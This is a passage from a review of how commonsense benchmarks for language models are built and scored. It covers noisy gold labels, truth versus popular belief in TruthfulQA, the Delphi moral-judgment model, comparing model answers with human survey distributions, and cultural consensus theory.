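A longer test makes the models less likely to swap ranks, but A's average lead in percentage points remains about a quarter of what it should be. Running the models again on the same test doesn't help either, because the labels stay fixed once the annotators have voted, so an unlucky set of labels will favour the same model every time.

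Real models often score this close together. Kejriwal and colleagues note that less than one point separated several models on the public ranking for CosmosQA, another commonsense test. When Mousavi and colleagues tested models on Social IQa, GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's later model o1 scored 80%. Without the 576 flawed questions, GPT-4 scored 90% and o1 92%. These figures imply that GPT-4 matched the answer key on roughly 60% of the flawed questions and o1 on only about 51%, so GPT-4's original lead came entirely from questions the readers had rejected. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) addresses, for commonsense tests in general, whether the order of models on a cleaned test is a better guide to how they do elsewhere.

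Benchmark users could check a close result if they had every annotator's answers. They could build many answer keys, each from a random selection of the annotators, and count how often the leading model still scores highest. Santos and colleagues published the individual labels for TG-CSR, which makes this possible. ComVE came with only one label per question, so Kejriwal and colleagues had to buy 10,000 new labels.

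## Whether a test should reward truth or common belief

New annotators can share an old mistake, so their votes show whether a gold label matches common belief, not whether it is true. Test makers have to decide whether to reward truth or common belief.

### Where truth and belief conflict

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Widely believed | A hammer dropped on a toe hurts | Sugar makes children hyperactive |
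| Not widely believed | A ball dropped by someone walking lands ahead of the point where they let go | Water runs uphill |

Suppose a commonsense test takes its gold labels from majority opinion, and a truthfulness test takes them from the best evidence. Both tests require a model to accept the statement about the hammer and reject the one about water. But they require opposite answers to the statement about sugar, so no model can get that one right on both tests.

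They also conflict over the dropped ball, for the same reason. When most people believe something false, they reject the truth that contradicts it. But truths that few people have thought about, such as that plants need potassium, don't belong in a commonsense test.

Even a few questions where the popular answer is false can matter when models score close to 100%. If a test of 1,000 questions has 30 of these and its answer key follows popular opinion, a model that is always right will score 97%, while one that repeats the 30 errors and gets everything else right will score 100%.

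### A test of popular falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the best-known test aimed at false beliefs, *TruthfulQA*. They expected some people to answer each of its 817 questions falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The true answer is nothing in particular, but OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

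Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text a model learned from. They contrast it with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). The model hadn't learned enough from its training text to multiply correctly, whereas its wrong answer about knuckles came from learning what people write. Larger models imitate text better, so Lin and colleagues expected them to make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error and more imitative falsehoods.

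Their standard of truth is strict. They count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false, even though it is true according to astrology. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. Because a model could score 100% by always giving that answer, they also judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives their results for four sizes of GPT-3. The last column is the fourth divided by the third.

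| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The paper's most famous finding was that the largest model was the least truthful. But about a fifth of the informative answers were true at every model size. The small models scored better mainly because their answers were more often harmless statements that didn't address the question. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

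The multiple-choice version is better evidence that greater size itself lowered scores, because a model could not avoid the question. On this version, the largest model in another family, GPT-Neo/J, scored 12 points below the smallest.

The questions might also have been hard for some other reason. Lin and colleagues had thrown out questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. To check for other causes, they turned each question into ordinary trivia or common sense by changing one to three words. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions, which suggests that the original questions were hard mainly because of the misconceptions, not their style.

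The best result on TruthfulQA was 58%, from GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers. A person scored 94%, but had internet access and about two minutes per question, so that score doesn't measure how many people know the truth without looking it up. Lin and colleagues also didn't survey how many people hold each misconception. Some, such as the belief that the US government caused the 9/11 attacks, are probably held by a minority, and on those a commonsense test that rewarded common belief would mark the same answers correct as TruthfulQA does.

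### Later scores and flaws in the test

The decline with size did not last. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report newer models from several companies whose largest versions did better than the smaller ones. The companies had used methods such as training the models to follow human preferences or filtering the training text more carefully. Progress was still slow at first. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that GPT-4 got less than 60% of the multiple-choice questions right.

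By 2025 the test's makers thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they had tried, was probably close to human performance. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* adds that larger models now seem to do better even when trained only to predict text. Models with further training did much better than others of similar general ability. The test's makers attribute scores to background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which the further training strengthens. If every company's models had that orientation, the remaining differences in score would mostly reflect knowledge.

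The new version of the test also changes the multiple-choice format. In the original, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. The new version offers one true and one false answer. According to *DISCO* (2025), it also corrects typos and drops outdated questions.

The new version has its own weakness, which is that a model can score well on it without seeing the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 83%. Part of that score probably reflects knowledge, since anyone who reads "Nothing happens if you crack your knuckles" next to "You may develop arthritis" can work out the question and answer it.

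But knowledge can't explain the results of Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) in *Judging by the Cover*. They used a simple formula based on only six features of an answer's wording, including its length, its number of negations and how much it hedges. The formula picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The project's page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. It also reports that 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. However, the leaderboard is a poor guide to the best models, since a model with only 8 billion parameters led it that May.

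The negations follow from the choice of questions. If every question is about a popular falsehood, the true answer usually denies it, so a model can do well by contradicting whatever sounds familiar. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most clearly revealed the true answer, keeping 476 of 790. Their formula's accuracy fell to 52%, but the ranking of 14 models hardly changed. Another remedy would be to add questions about popular beliefs that are true, such as that a dropped hammer hurts. A model that had only learned to contradict people would get these wrong.

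Other studies comparing how often models and people accept myths have had mixed results. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), four models accepted 8% to 24% of psychological myths under a neutral prompt, compared with 63% and 51% in two sets of human results. The models accepted more myths when the prompt expressed belief in them. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the opposite for myths about autism, which models endorsed about 45% of the time and people about 36%. A model can evidently avoid popular errors on one subject and still repeat them on another.

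### Three aims and their answer keys

Whether a model should repeat a popular error depends on what people want it for. A tester may want a system that is right, one that predicts what people think, or one that reasons as people do, errors included, and each aim needs its own answer key. The ball that leaves a spiral tube is a convenient example because the students in the 1980 study were almost evenly split on whether the ball would travel in a straight line or a curve.

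| Aim | Gold label for the ball's path | Some uses |
|---|---|---|
| Be right | A straight line | Medical advice, engineering, household robots |
| Predict what people think | About half of these students will draw a curve | Planning a lesson, testing a product, drafting a public warning |
| Reason as people do | A curve about half of the time, with the mistakes that usually go with it | Psychological theories, simulated participants in a pilot study |

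Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* from *human-like* systems, which separates the first aim from the last. A human-level system matches or exceeds people's accuracy, while a human-like system gives answers similar to people's, with similar errors, uncertainty and spread of opinion. A program that solves every mathematics problem by methods no person would use is human-level but not human-like. A system can predict what people believe without its own beliefs being either, just as a pollster can forecast an election without sharing the voters' views.

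If a test is meant to reward truth, its gold label should be the best-supported answer, with a source others can check. Lin and colleagues attached a source to each TruthfulQA question. A majority vote is an easier substitute that works when nearly everyone is right, as with the hammer. Ying and colleagues think copying human errors could be counterproductive in fields with a clear standard of correctness, such as theorem proving.

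To test how well a system predicts what people believe, the test maker needs to record how many people gave each answer, who they were and when they answered. The label doesn't depend on whether the popular answer is true. A physics teacher could use such predictions to decide which mistakes to discuss in class. The teacher also needs the right answers, so this use combines the first two aims, as many practical uses do.

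A system meant to reason as people do should match both the share of people who give each answer and the way one person's answers go together. Ying and colleagues point out that a person's errors tend to be related, and that a simulated individual's errors should be too. In the study of moving balls, 51% of students drew a curve for the spiral tube and 30% for the ball on a string. If a system chose each answer separately at random at those rates, about 15% of its simulated students would make both mistakes. Among real students the figure could be as high as 30%, if everyone who was wrong about the string was also wrong about the tube. The test's maker therefore has to record which answers came from the same person.

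Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't show that a system reaches its answers the way people do. Ying and colleagues accept this and define "human-like" by behaviour alone.

Ying and colleagues also argue that people can work more easily with a system that behaves like them, because they can predict what it will do. This is a good reason to build systems that communicate and plan in familiar ways, but a weaker reason to give them false beliefs. A robot that shared its owner's mistakes about falling objects would be easier to predict but more likely to drop things. Ying and colleagues give no general rule for which errors to copy. They would leave out racial and gender prejudice, for example, but they note that an accurate model of people has to include some of their other biases.

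### Moral judgments and Delphi

Evidence can settle questions about sugar or moving balls. But many questions about how people should behave, such as whether a married woman should stay at home, have no agreed fact to use as a gold label. Ying and colleagues call it "fundamentally misguided" to use a fixed label for such subjective judgments, and recommend comparing models with the whole range of human answers.

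What people think is still a matter of fact that a survey can establish. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's crime usually wants advice rather than a poll result. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how easily a report of popular opinion can be mistaken for advice.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million judgments of everyday acts, mostly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the model, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) gives a revised account. A user types in an act, and Delphi replies with a short verdict. Its verdict is "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

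Delphi matched the crowd workers on 92.8% of the judgments it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, which had learned from a very large number of similar judgments, while GPT-4 was given no examples. Adding examples raised GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%. These scores measure how well a model predicts the workers' opinions, so they would be just as high if the workers were prejudiced.

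The public soon found flaws in Delphi's judgements. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and some in favour of genocide. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon after, users had to accept terms and conditions before asking a question.

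Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project, not just to bad outputs. They make several separate points:

- At best, such a model imitates the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it.
- The average opinion is no substitute for ethics, because people revise their moral views through debate and dissent.
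- Delphi's makers presented it as a description of people's morals, but "It's wrong" is a moral judgment, whatever data lie behind it.
- The training data mix morality with other matters. Delphi replied "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral.

They conclude that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy". Nobody can hold the model responsible for its verdicts, which may also cut short the debate that ethics depends on.

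The 2025 account reads partly as a reply. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of participants in the United States, and publish the data "without necessarily endorsing" them. They acknowledge Delphi's biases and its limited awareness of other cultures. They argue that starting from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from a few principles the researchers choose.

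Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. He later added that principles of justice should correct those judgments, and that the judgments should also help shape the principles. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the part that starts from people's judgments, and they propose adding principles to correct shared prejudices.

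This answers the complaint that Delphi's ethics are only a crowd's average opinion, but it means giving up the idea that a crowd can supply the gold label. If a principle overrules the workers, someone has to choose and defend that principle. The reply is weaker on the third objection. If Delphi's output is a prediction, it could be worded as "Most of the US workers we asked would call this wrong". That sentence can be checked against a survey, and it leaves the user free to disagree.

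A test of moral competence could also assess how a model reasons, for example whether it identifies the relevant facts and treats similar cases alike. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios.

### Asking what is true and what people think

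One system could meet the first two aims if it distinguished what is true from what most people think. There is some reason to expect that language models can do this. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that a model learns to recognise kinds of writers, and that reliable writers share features. In experiments with true and false equations, models could extend a writer's truthfulness to new kinds of equation only if the training data contained a recognisable group of truthful writers. A model that can tell a medical reference book from a conspiracy website has a basis for giving the kind of answer found in either.

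Existing models don't always separate what is true from what someone believes. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that models were fairly willing to accept that "James believes that *p*" when *p* was false, which is right because James can believe false things. But when users described a false belief of their own, models often corrected it instead of confirming that the user held it.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, took claims that fact-checkers had found to be false and reworded them as uncertain statements. Three models changed their verdict from false to not false in 25% of cases. Their verdicts also had a small but statistically significant correlation with their estimates of how often people make such statements. So a model's idea of what people commonly say may influence its judgment of what is true, though the effect appears to be weak.

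Models can also underestimate how widely people agree. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate a group of people rating the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". 95% of its responses agreed with the statement, but only 40% predicted that other people would agree, whereas nearly all the human raters predicted that others would. This is one statement and an old model, but it shows that a model can give a common opinion without identifying it as common.

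A direct test would pair a question about what is true with one about what people believe. For example, where does a ball land when someone drops it while walking, and what do students most often answer? The ball lands ahead of the point of release, but the students' most common answer was that it falls straight down. A model that answers "ahead" and then "straight down" has distinguished the truth from the common belief. A model that answers "straight down" both times also predicts the students' answer correctly, but perhaps only because it repeats its own wrong answer. The test would also need some questions whose popular answer is true, so that a model couldn't pass by always predicting that people are wrong.

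The third aim is harder to combine with the others because the system has to reason as if it did not know the right answer. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) asked models to play participants answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With the most advanced model, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, whereas real people's guesses vary widely. The paper calls this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and reports that it grew as models became larger and better trained to follow instructions.

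Making the models less accurate would not be enough to fix this. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups discussed a logic puzzle and reached unanimous answers more often than the human groups they were meant to reproduce, and those answers were mostly wrong. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), models simulated survey respondents who read misinformation. The simulated respondents were willing to share almost exactly what they believed, while real people's beliefs and sharing were much less closely linked. A tester who wants a model to stand in for people therefore has to check how its answers vary and relate to one another, as well as how many are wrong.

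## Scoring a model against a population instead of an answer key

Testers can evaluate a model without gold labels by giving it the same survey that people took and comparing the answers. Nguyen and colleagues (PNAS Nexus, February 2026) did this with 35 language models, using ratings that Whiting and Watts had collected from 2,046 people. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of the 4,407 statements and whether most people would agree. They asked the two questions in separate chats so that one answer could not influence the other.

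The researchers needed to know how likely each model was to answer "yes". Many models reveal the probability they assign to each possible next word. For those that don't, the researchers asked the same question 23 to 50 times and counted the answers.

All the models except GPT-5 (August 2025) date from June 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced the older ones, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of current AI.

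### Each model as one respondent

Nguyen and colleagues first treated each model as one more participant, taking the more probable of "yes" and "no" as its answer. They then gave it the same three scores they gave people, which were consensus (matching the human majority), awareness (predicting that majority), and commonsensicality (the two combined). The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
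|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 48.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The median person scored 79.4%. To compare a model with a person, the researchers counted only the 50 statements that person had rated. By this measure, 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus beat about a third.

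These rankings make small differences look large, because a score based on 50 statements is imprecise. Suppose every person would score exactly 79.4% on an endless list of statements, and a model would score 82.3%. On 50 statements, with chance affecting their results independently, the model would still beat only about 64% of the people. Real people differ, but a model that beats 64.5% of them may be only slightly better than average, or slightly better than nearly everyone.

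People also had a small advantage, because their own votes helped decide the majority. When the researchers let each model vote too, every model's score rose by one or two points and the ranking hardly changed.

Within a family of models, larger ones usually scored higher, by an average of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size (the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13). But the smallest of three LLaMA-2 models scored 75.0%, well above the two larger ones, and Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Scores had no clear relation to how often users preferred a model's replies on LMArena, a public website where people compare models in pairs.

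The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. In another test, the researchers told three models that they were independent participants in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, which would have moved it from well below the human median to near the top of the list. GPT-3.5's score fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. A ranking based on one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

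### Each model as a whole population

Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a crowd. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 90%, they treated this as a population in which 90% of people say yes. They then calculated each statement's commonsensicality score from the simulated crowd and compared it with the score from real people.

The best models, Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B, had correlations of 0.41 to 0.43 with the human scores, while GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.13. For comparison, the correlation between two random halves of the human sample was 0.60. Even the most accurate crowd, from Flan-T5-XXL, was off by 21 points on a typical statement.

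The gap between 0.43 and 0.60 probably understates how far the models fall short, because scores from half the raters contain more chance error than the full-sample scores used to judge the models. The full-sample scores have an estimated reliability of 0.75, so a perfect simulation of the population would correlate with them at about √0.75, or 0.87.

Another weakness of a correlation between these scores is that it ignores which side the majority is on. Suppose 90% of people accept a statement and all of them predict that most others will. Its commonsensicality is √(0.8 × 1), or 89%. If 90% of a simulated crowd reject the statement and everyone predicts the rejection, it also scores 89%. The two scores match even though the crowd and the people disagree about the statement. A high correlation shows that a model can tell which statements are contested, but testers also need to compare the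 answers themselves.

Like people, most of the simulated crowds agreed more about facts than about opinions. But Gemini Pro 1.0's crowd agreed more about figures of speech, such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth", than about plain statements, while people agreed more about plain statements.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

A simple way to compare the answers themselves is the total variation distance. If a share *p*(*k*) of people and a share *q*(*k*) of the model's responses choose option *k*, the distance is

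½ × Σ |*p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)|,

where the sum runs over all the options. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and the model never choose the same option. For a yes/no question, it is just the difference between the two shares of "yes".

Take "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people (57%) accepted. The table compares four imaginary models with these people.

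| Model's answers | Matches the majority? | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% yes | Yes | 0.43 |
| 90% yes, 10% no | Yes | 0.33 |
| 45% yes, 55% no | No | 0.12 |
| 100% no | No | 0.57 |

The model that answers "yes" 45% of the time is by far the closest to people, but it counts as wrong when scored against the majority vote. The model that always says yes gets full credit, although 43% of the people said no.

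A tester would average this distance over many statements. For any one statement, the human share is uncertain. With 21 raters, a share of 57% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Even a model that output the true share would be about 9 points away from the sample on average. With 100 raters, it would be about 4 points away.

The choice of distance measure can also change the conclusion. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with people who had answered a survey about security. On one measure, the models looked close both to each other and to the people. On another, which penalises errors in the individual shares more heavily, most of the models were far from the people. Test designers should therefore state in advance which measure they will use, and preferably report how far apart two groups of people are on the same measure.

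### Questions with several good answers

Comparing shares also works for questions that people answer in their own words. *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of why someone boiled water. Most people would probably think of tea or cooking, but someone who lives where the water is unsafe may think of killing germs.

Their test has 101 short descriptions of everyday events, each with something left unsaid, such as where a person is putting cheese on a pizza. Scoring takes four steps:

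1. A hundred crowd workers each supply an answer.
2. The researchers, or a program, group answers that mean the same thing, so that "kettle" and "teapot" count as one.
3. The model answers many times, and each answer goes into the group it fits.
4. A formula compares the share of people in each group with the share of the model's answers.

The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*k*) × log(*p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*)). It penalises a model heavily for almost never giving an answer that many people give. If the model never gives that answer, the penalty is infinite, so Cheng and colleagues add one imaginary answer to every group before calculating the shares.

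The paper uses 100 answers per question because, with no more than eight groups of answers, a sample that size keeps the groups' shares close (by the paper's definition) to the true ones at least 95% of the time. People matched the crowd's answers far better than the language models did.

Before scoring this test, the researchers throw out crowd answers they judge to be wrong. They still have to decide what counts as wrong, but they no longer have to choose the single best answer.

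A less demanding approach accepts any reasonable answer without counting how many people give it. Junias and Pacheco (2026) took this approach in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, which expands 4,999 questions from CommonsenseQA. A language model wrote and filtered candidate answers, leaving three plausible and four implausible answers for each question. A program then joined them in pairs. For a question about where Sammy might go to be around people, one correct option is "local events AND social venues", and another is "NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks".

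To check the labels, two annotators applied Whiting and Watts's method to 250 of the questions. For each candidate answer, they recorded whether they thought it was correct and whether they thought most others would agree. (The paper swaps the usual names, calling the annotator's own belief "awareness" and the belief about others "consensus".) The two annotators' agreement was 0.84 for their own beliefs and 0.91 for their predictions about others, where 1 is perfect agreement.

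The two questions can reveal when an annotator accepts a label but expects others to reject it. But two annotators can't show what share of a population accepts an answer. They can only guess, and if they have similar backgrounds, they may make the same wrong guess.

The check also showed that errors build up when a program combines answers. After the annotators settled their disagreements, 96% of the "OR" labels were right, but only 74% of the "NEITHER/NOR" labels were. The models did especially badly on the "NEITHER/NOR" questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B chose the gold label 72% of the time on both the original CommonsenseQA and the "AND" questions, but only 14% on the "NEITHER/NOR" questions, where guessing would give 25%. Wrong labels can't explain most of that drop. The model may have kept choosing plausible answers when the question asked for implausible ones.

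Accepting several answers works better for open questions than for yes/no statements. If a test accepted both "yes" and "no" for the claim that eighty percent of success is showing up, every model would pass.

### Working out the answer key from agreement

Anthropologists had a related problem long before language models. A researcher who asks villagers which diseases are contagious may not know what the community believes or which villagers know its beliefs best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among their answers, a method called cultural consensus theory. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares it to working out the answer key of a test while grading the people who took it.

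The theory starts from the idea that people who know the answers will agree with one another, while people who are guessing will agree only by luck. It makes three assumptions:

- The same answer key applies to everyone in the group.
- People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same key or guess alike.
- Each person has a fixed competence, *D*, which is the chance that they know the answer to any given question.

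Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses among the *L* options. Two people *i* and *j* will then give the same answer with probability

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*.

For true/false questions, *L* is 2, so if the two people match on a share *M* of the questions, the product of their competences is 2*M* − 1.

One pair gives only the product, but three people are enough to find each person's competence. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl answer 200 true/false questions:

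| Pair | Matching answers | Share | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 154 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ann and Carl | 145 | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Ben and Carl | 130 | 65% | 0.30 |

Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives her competence squared: 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81. Her competence is 0.9, so Ben's is 0.6 and Carl's is 0.5. With more people, no set of competences will match every product exactly, so a computer finds the values that fit best.

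The method then infers the answer key by giving more weight to competent people's answers. Including lucky guesses, Ann is right 95% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 75%. Suppose Ann answers "true" to a question and the others answer "false". The chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0475 if the answer is "true" and 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.03 if it is "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "true" now has a probability of 61%, although a majority vote would have chosen "false".

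Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. The competence estimates, which did not use the correct answers, correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The inferred key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two of them low scorers, it was still right on 37.

The theory also includes a check on whether a shared key exists. If it does, one factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The main factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%, so the researchers could infer a key with confidence. Another 23 sets of answers were about which diseases call for "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction many writers had assumed people in Latin America shared. The two largest factors explained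 23% and 20%, and many people's answers were negatively correlated with the main one. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

Commonsense benchmarks would benefit from this check. A majority vote would have labelled all 27 diseases hot or cold, except for exact ties, and the labels would not have shown that the community had no common view.

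The theory assumes that people agree only through knowledge or luck, so it can't detect a mistake that most people share. The students' key had one wrong entry, because most of them wrongly believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. Similarly, if most of a group believes that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a spiral tube, the method will put the curve in the key and lower the estimated competence of anyone who correctly draws a straight line.

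It also needs many questions, since a single one reveals little about anyone's competence. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) presents an alternative that works on a single question by combining people's answers with their predictions of what others will answer. Whiting and Watts's second question already collects such predictions.

### Applying the theory to models

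Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied cultural consensus theory to ten language models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-70B. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as religion, trust and corruption. For each of ten countries, they inferred one answer key from people's answers and another from the models'. They compared the two keys and the strength of agreement within each group.

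On corruption and on science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did. The models' key matched the people's key on 80% to 88% of the corruption questions, but on less than half of the science and technology questions. On happiness, in the less ethnically diverse countries, the models agreed with one another less than people did, and the keys matched on only 36% of the questions.

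On corruption, a standard accuracy score would have shown that the models usually picked the popular answer, but not that they made opinion look more uniform than it is. The models' agreement is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers gave each of the ten models six versions of the prompt and treated the results as 60 respondents. Six sets of answers from one model are hardly independent, which by itself could make the group look more uniform.

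Pothugunta and Lalor also estimated the competence of the models and the people as a single group. In some subjects, certain models scored higher than people on average. A high score means only that the answers are close to the typical pattern, so the researchers warn against concluding that the models know a culture better than its members do. A person with unusual opinions may score low and still know what their neighbours think.

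### Whether majority scoring punishes better-informed models

Claude 3 Opus rejected the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would accept it. The model lost a point for consensus and gained one for awareness under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring. Nine of the 21 human raters also rejected the statement, and no fact shows who was right, so it is hard to interpret the lost point as a lack of common sense.

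The penalty is harder to defend when the popular answer is false, as with sugar and hyperactivity, though the awareness score reduces it. If 3% of the statements are popular errors, a model that rejects them, agrees with people about everything else and always predicts the majority correctly will score √(0.97 × 1), or 98.5%. With an ordinary answer key based on popular opinion, it would score 97%.

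One reply is that the score was only meant to measure shared belief, which is all that some testers want to measure. A more practical reply is to report awareness separately, since a model that answers a question correctly can also predict that many people will get it wrong. This changes the ranking a good deal. GPT-5 ranked 25th of the 35 models on consensus but 11th on awareness.

That difference doesn't prove that GPT-5 was better informed than the people it disagreed with, because models sometimes reject a statement by reading it too strictly. In some responses, GPT-4o disagreed that "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people use a fan or air conditioning instead. Most people would take the sentence to describe what people often do. A model that treats it as a claim about everyone has misunderstood it and deserves a lower consensus score.

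### Whose majority counts

The scores also depend on whom the researchers survey. If two of the 12 people who accepted the statement about success had rejected it, the majority would have rejected it too. Claude 3 Opus would then have gained the point for consensus and lost the one for awareness, without changing either answer. A larger sample makes such chance reversals less likely, but American crowd workers and Indian farmers could still have different majorities.

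Nguyen and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage because testers can survey the people who will use a system and score the model against them. Ordinary benchmarks depend just as much on their annotators, though their creators usually don't say so. The reply is convincing as long as testers name the group when they report the result. Others can check the claim that "this model matches the majority of US crowd workers on 80% of these statements", but not the claim that "this model has 80% of human common sense". The question about what "most people" think should also name the group.

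In a mixed group, the majority answer may hide two or more sets of beliefs, so testers could look for such divisions before scoring. Newer versions of cultural consensus theory allow several answer keys within one population, according to *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*.

### What a model's probabilities mean

A model's probability of 57% could be an estimate that 57% of people would agree. It could also reflect uncertainty about the answer, or about how to read the question. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical reason to treat the probability as a share of people, and rely on other studies in which doing so has worked reasonably well.

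GPT-4o's explanations give reason for doubt. Asked whether "one must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible", it sometimes answered "no" and then wrote that it tended to agree with this view. When the researchers told it to explain before answering, it never answered "no" in 100 attempts. Evidently, some of the imaginary people rejected the statement only because the model had to answer before explaining.

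Testers can avoid this problem by asking the model to estimate what percentage of people would agree, as Saha and colleagues did with survey questions from different years. This tests what the model knows about people's opinions, not whether a crowd of simulated people would behave like a real one.

Many models also give almost the same answer every time. If 57% of people agree with a statement and 43% disagree, a model that always says yes is off by 0.43, however often a tester repeats the question. Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because that training rewards a single preferred answer. *SimBench* (2025) supports this explanation. Models with this training matched people's answers better on questions where people mostly agree, while models without it did better where people disagree.

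The problem extends beyond yes/no questions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat experiments on business decisions and found that the models' answers varied too little. In some experiments, this lack of variation accounted for more than 70% of the distance between models and people.

Testers can make answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. Nguyen and colleagues left it at the default of 1. If a model chooses only between "yes" and "no", and says yes 95% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers this to about 81%. But no temperature will lower it below 50%, so this can't correct a model that favours the answer most people reject. Raising the temperature also makes the answers to every statement more varied, not just the answers to statements that divide people.

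Near-certainty is a serious fault in a model that stands in for survey respondents, but a model that helps one person cook dinner can reasonably give the same sensible answer each time.

### The cost of asking many people

Surveying a population costs more than writing an answer key. Cheng and colleagues paid 15 cents per answer, so 100 answers to a question cost $15. At that rate, a test as large as CommonsenseQA would cost about $184,000 instead of about $4,000.

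Where people share a clear set of beliefs, a small group can establish the answer key. Romney and colleagues calculated that if people know 70% of the answers on average, nine of them can settle at least 95% of true/false questions with 99% confidence. If they know only half, it takes 23 people. These figures depend on the theory's assumptions, and a group of nine gives only a rough idea of how opinion is divided.

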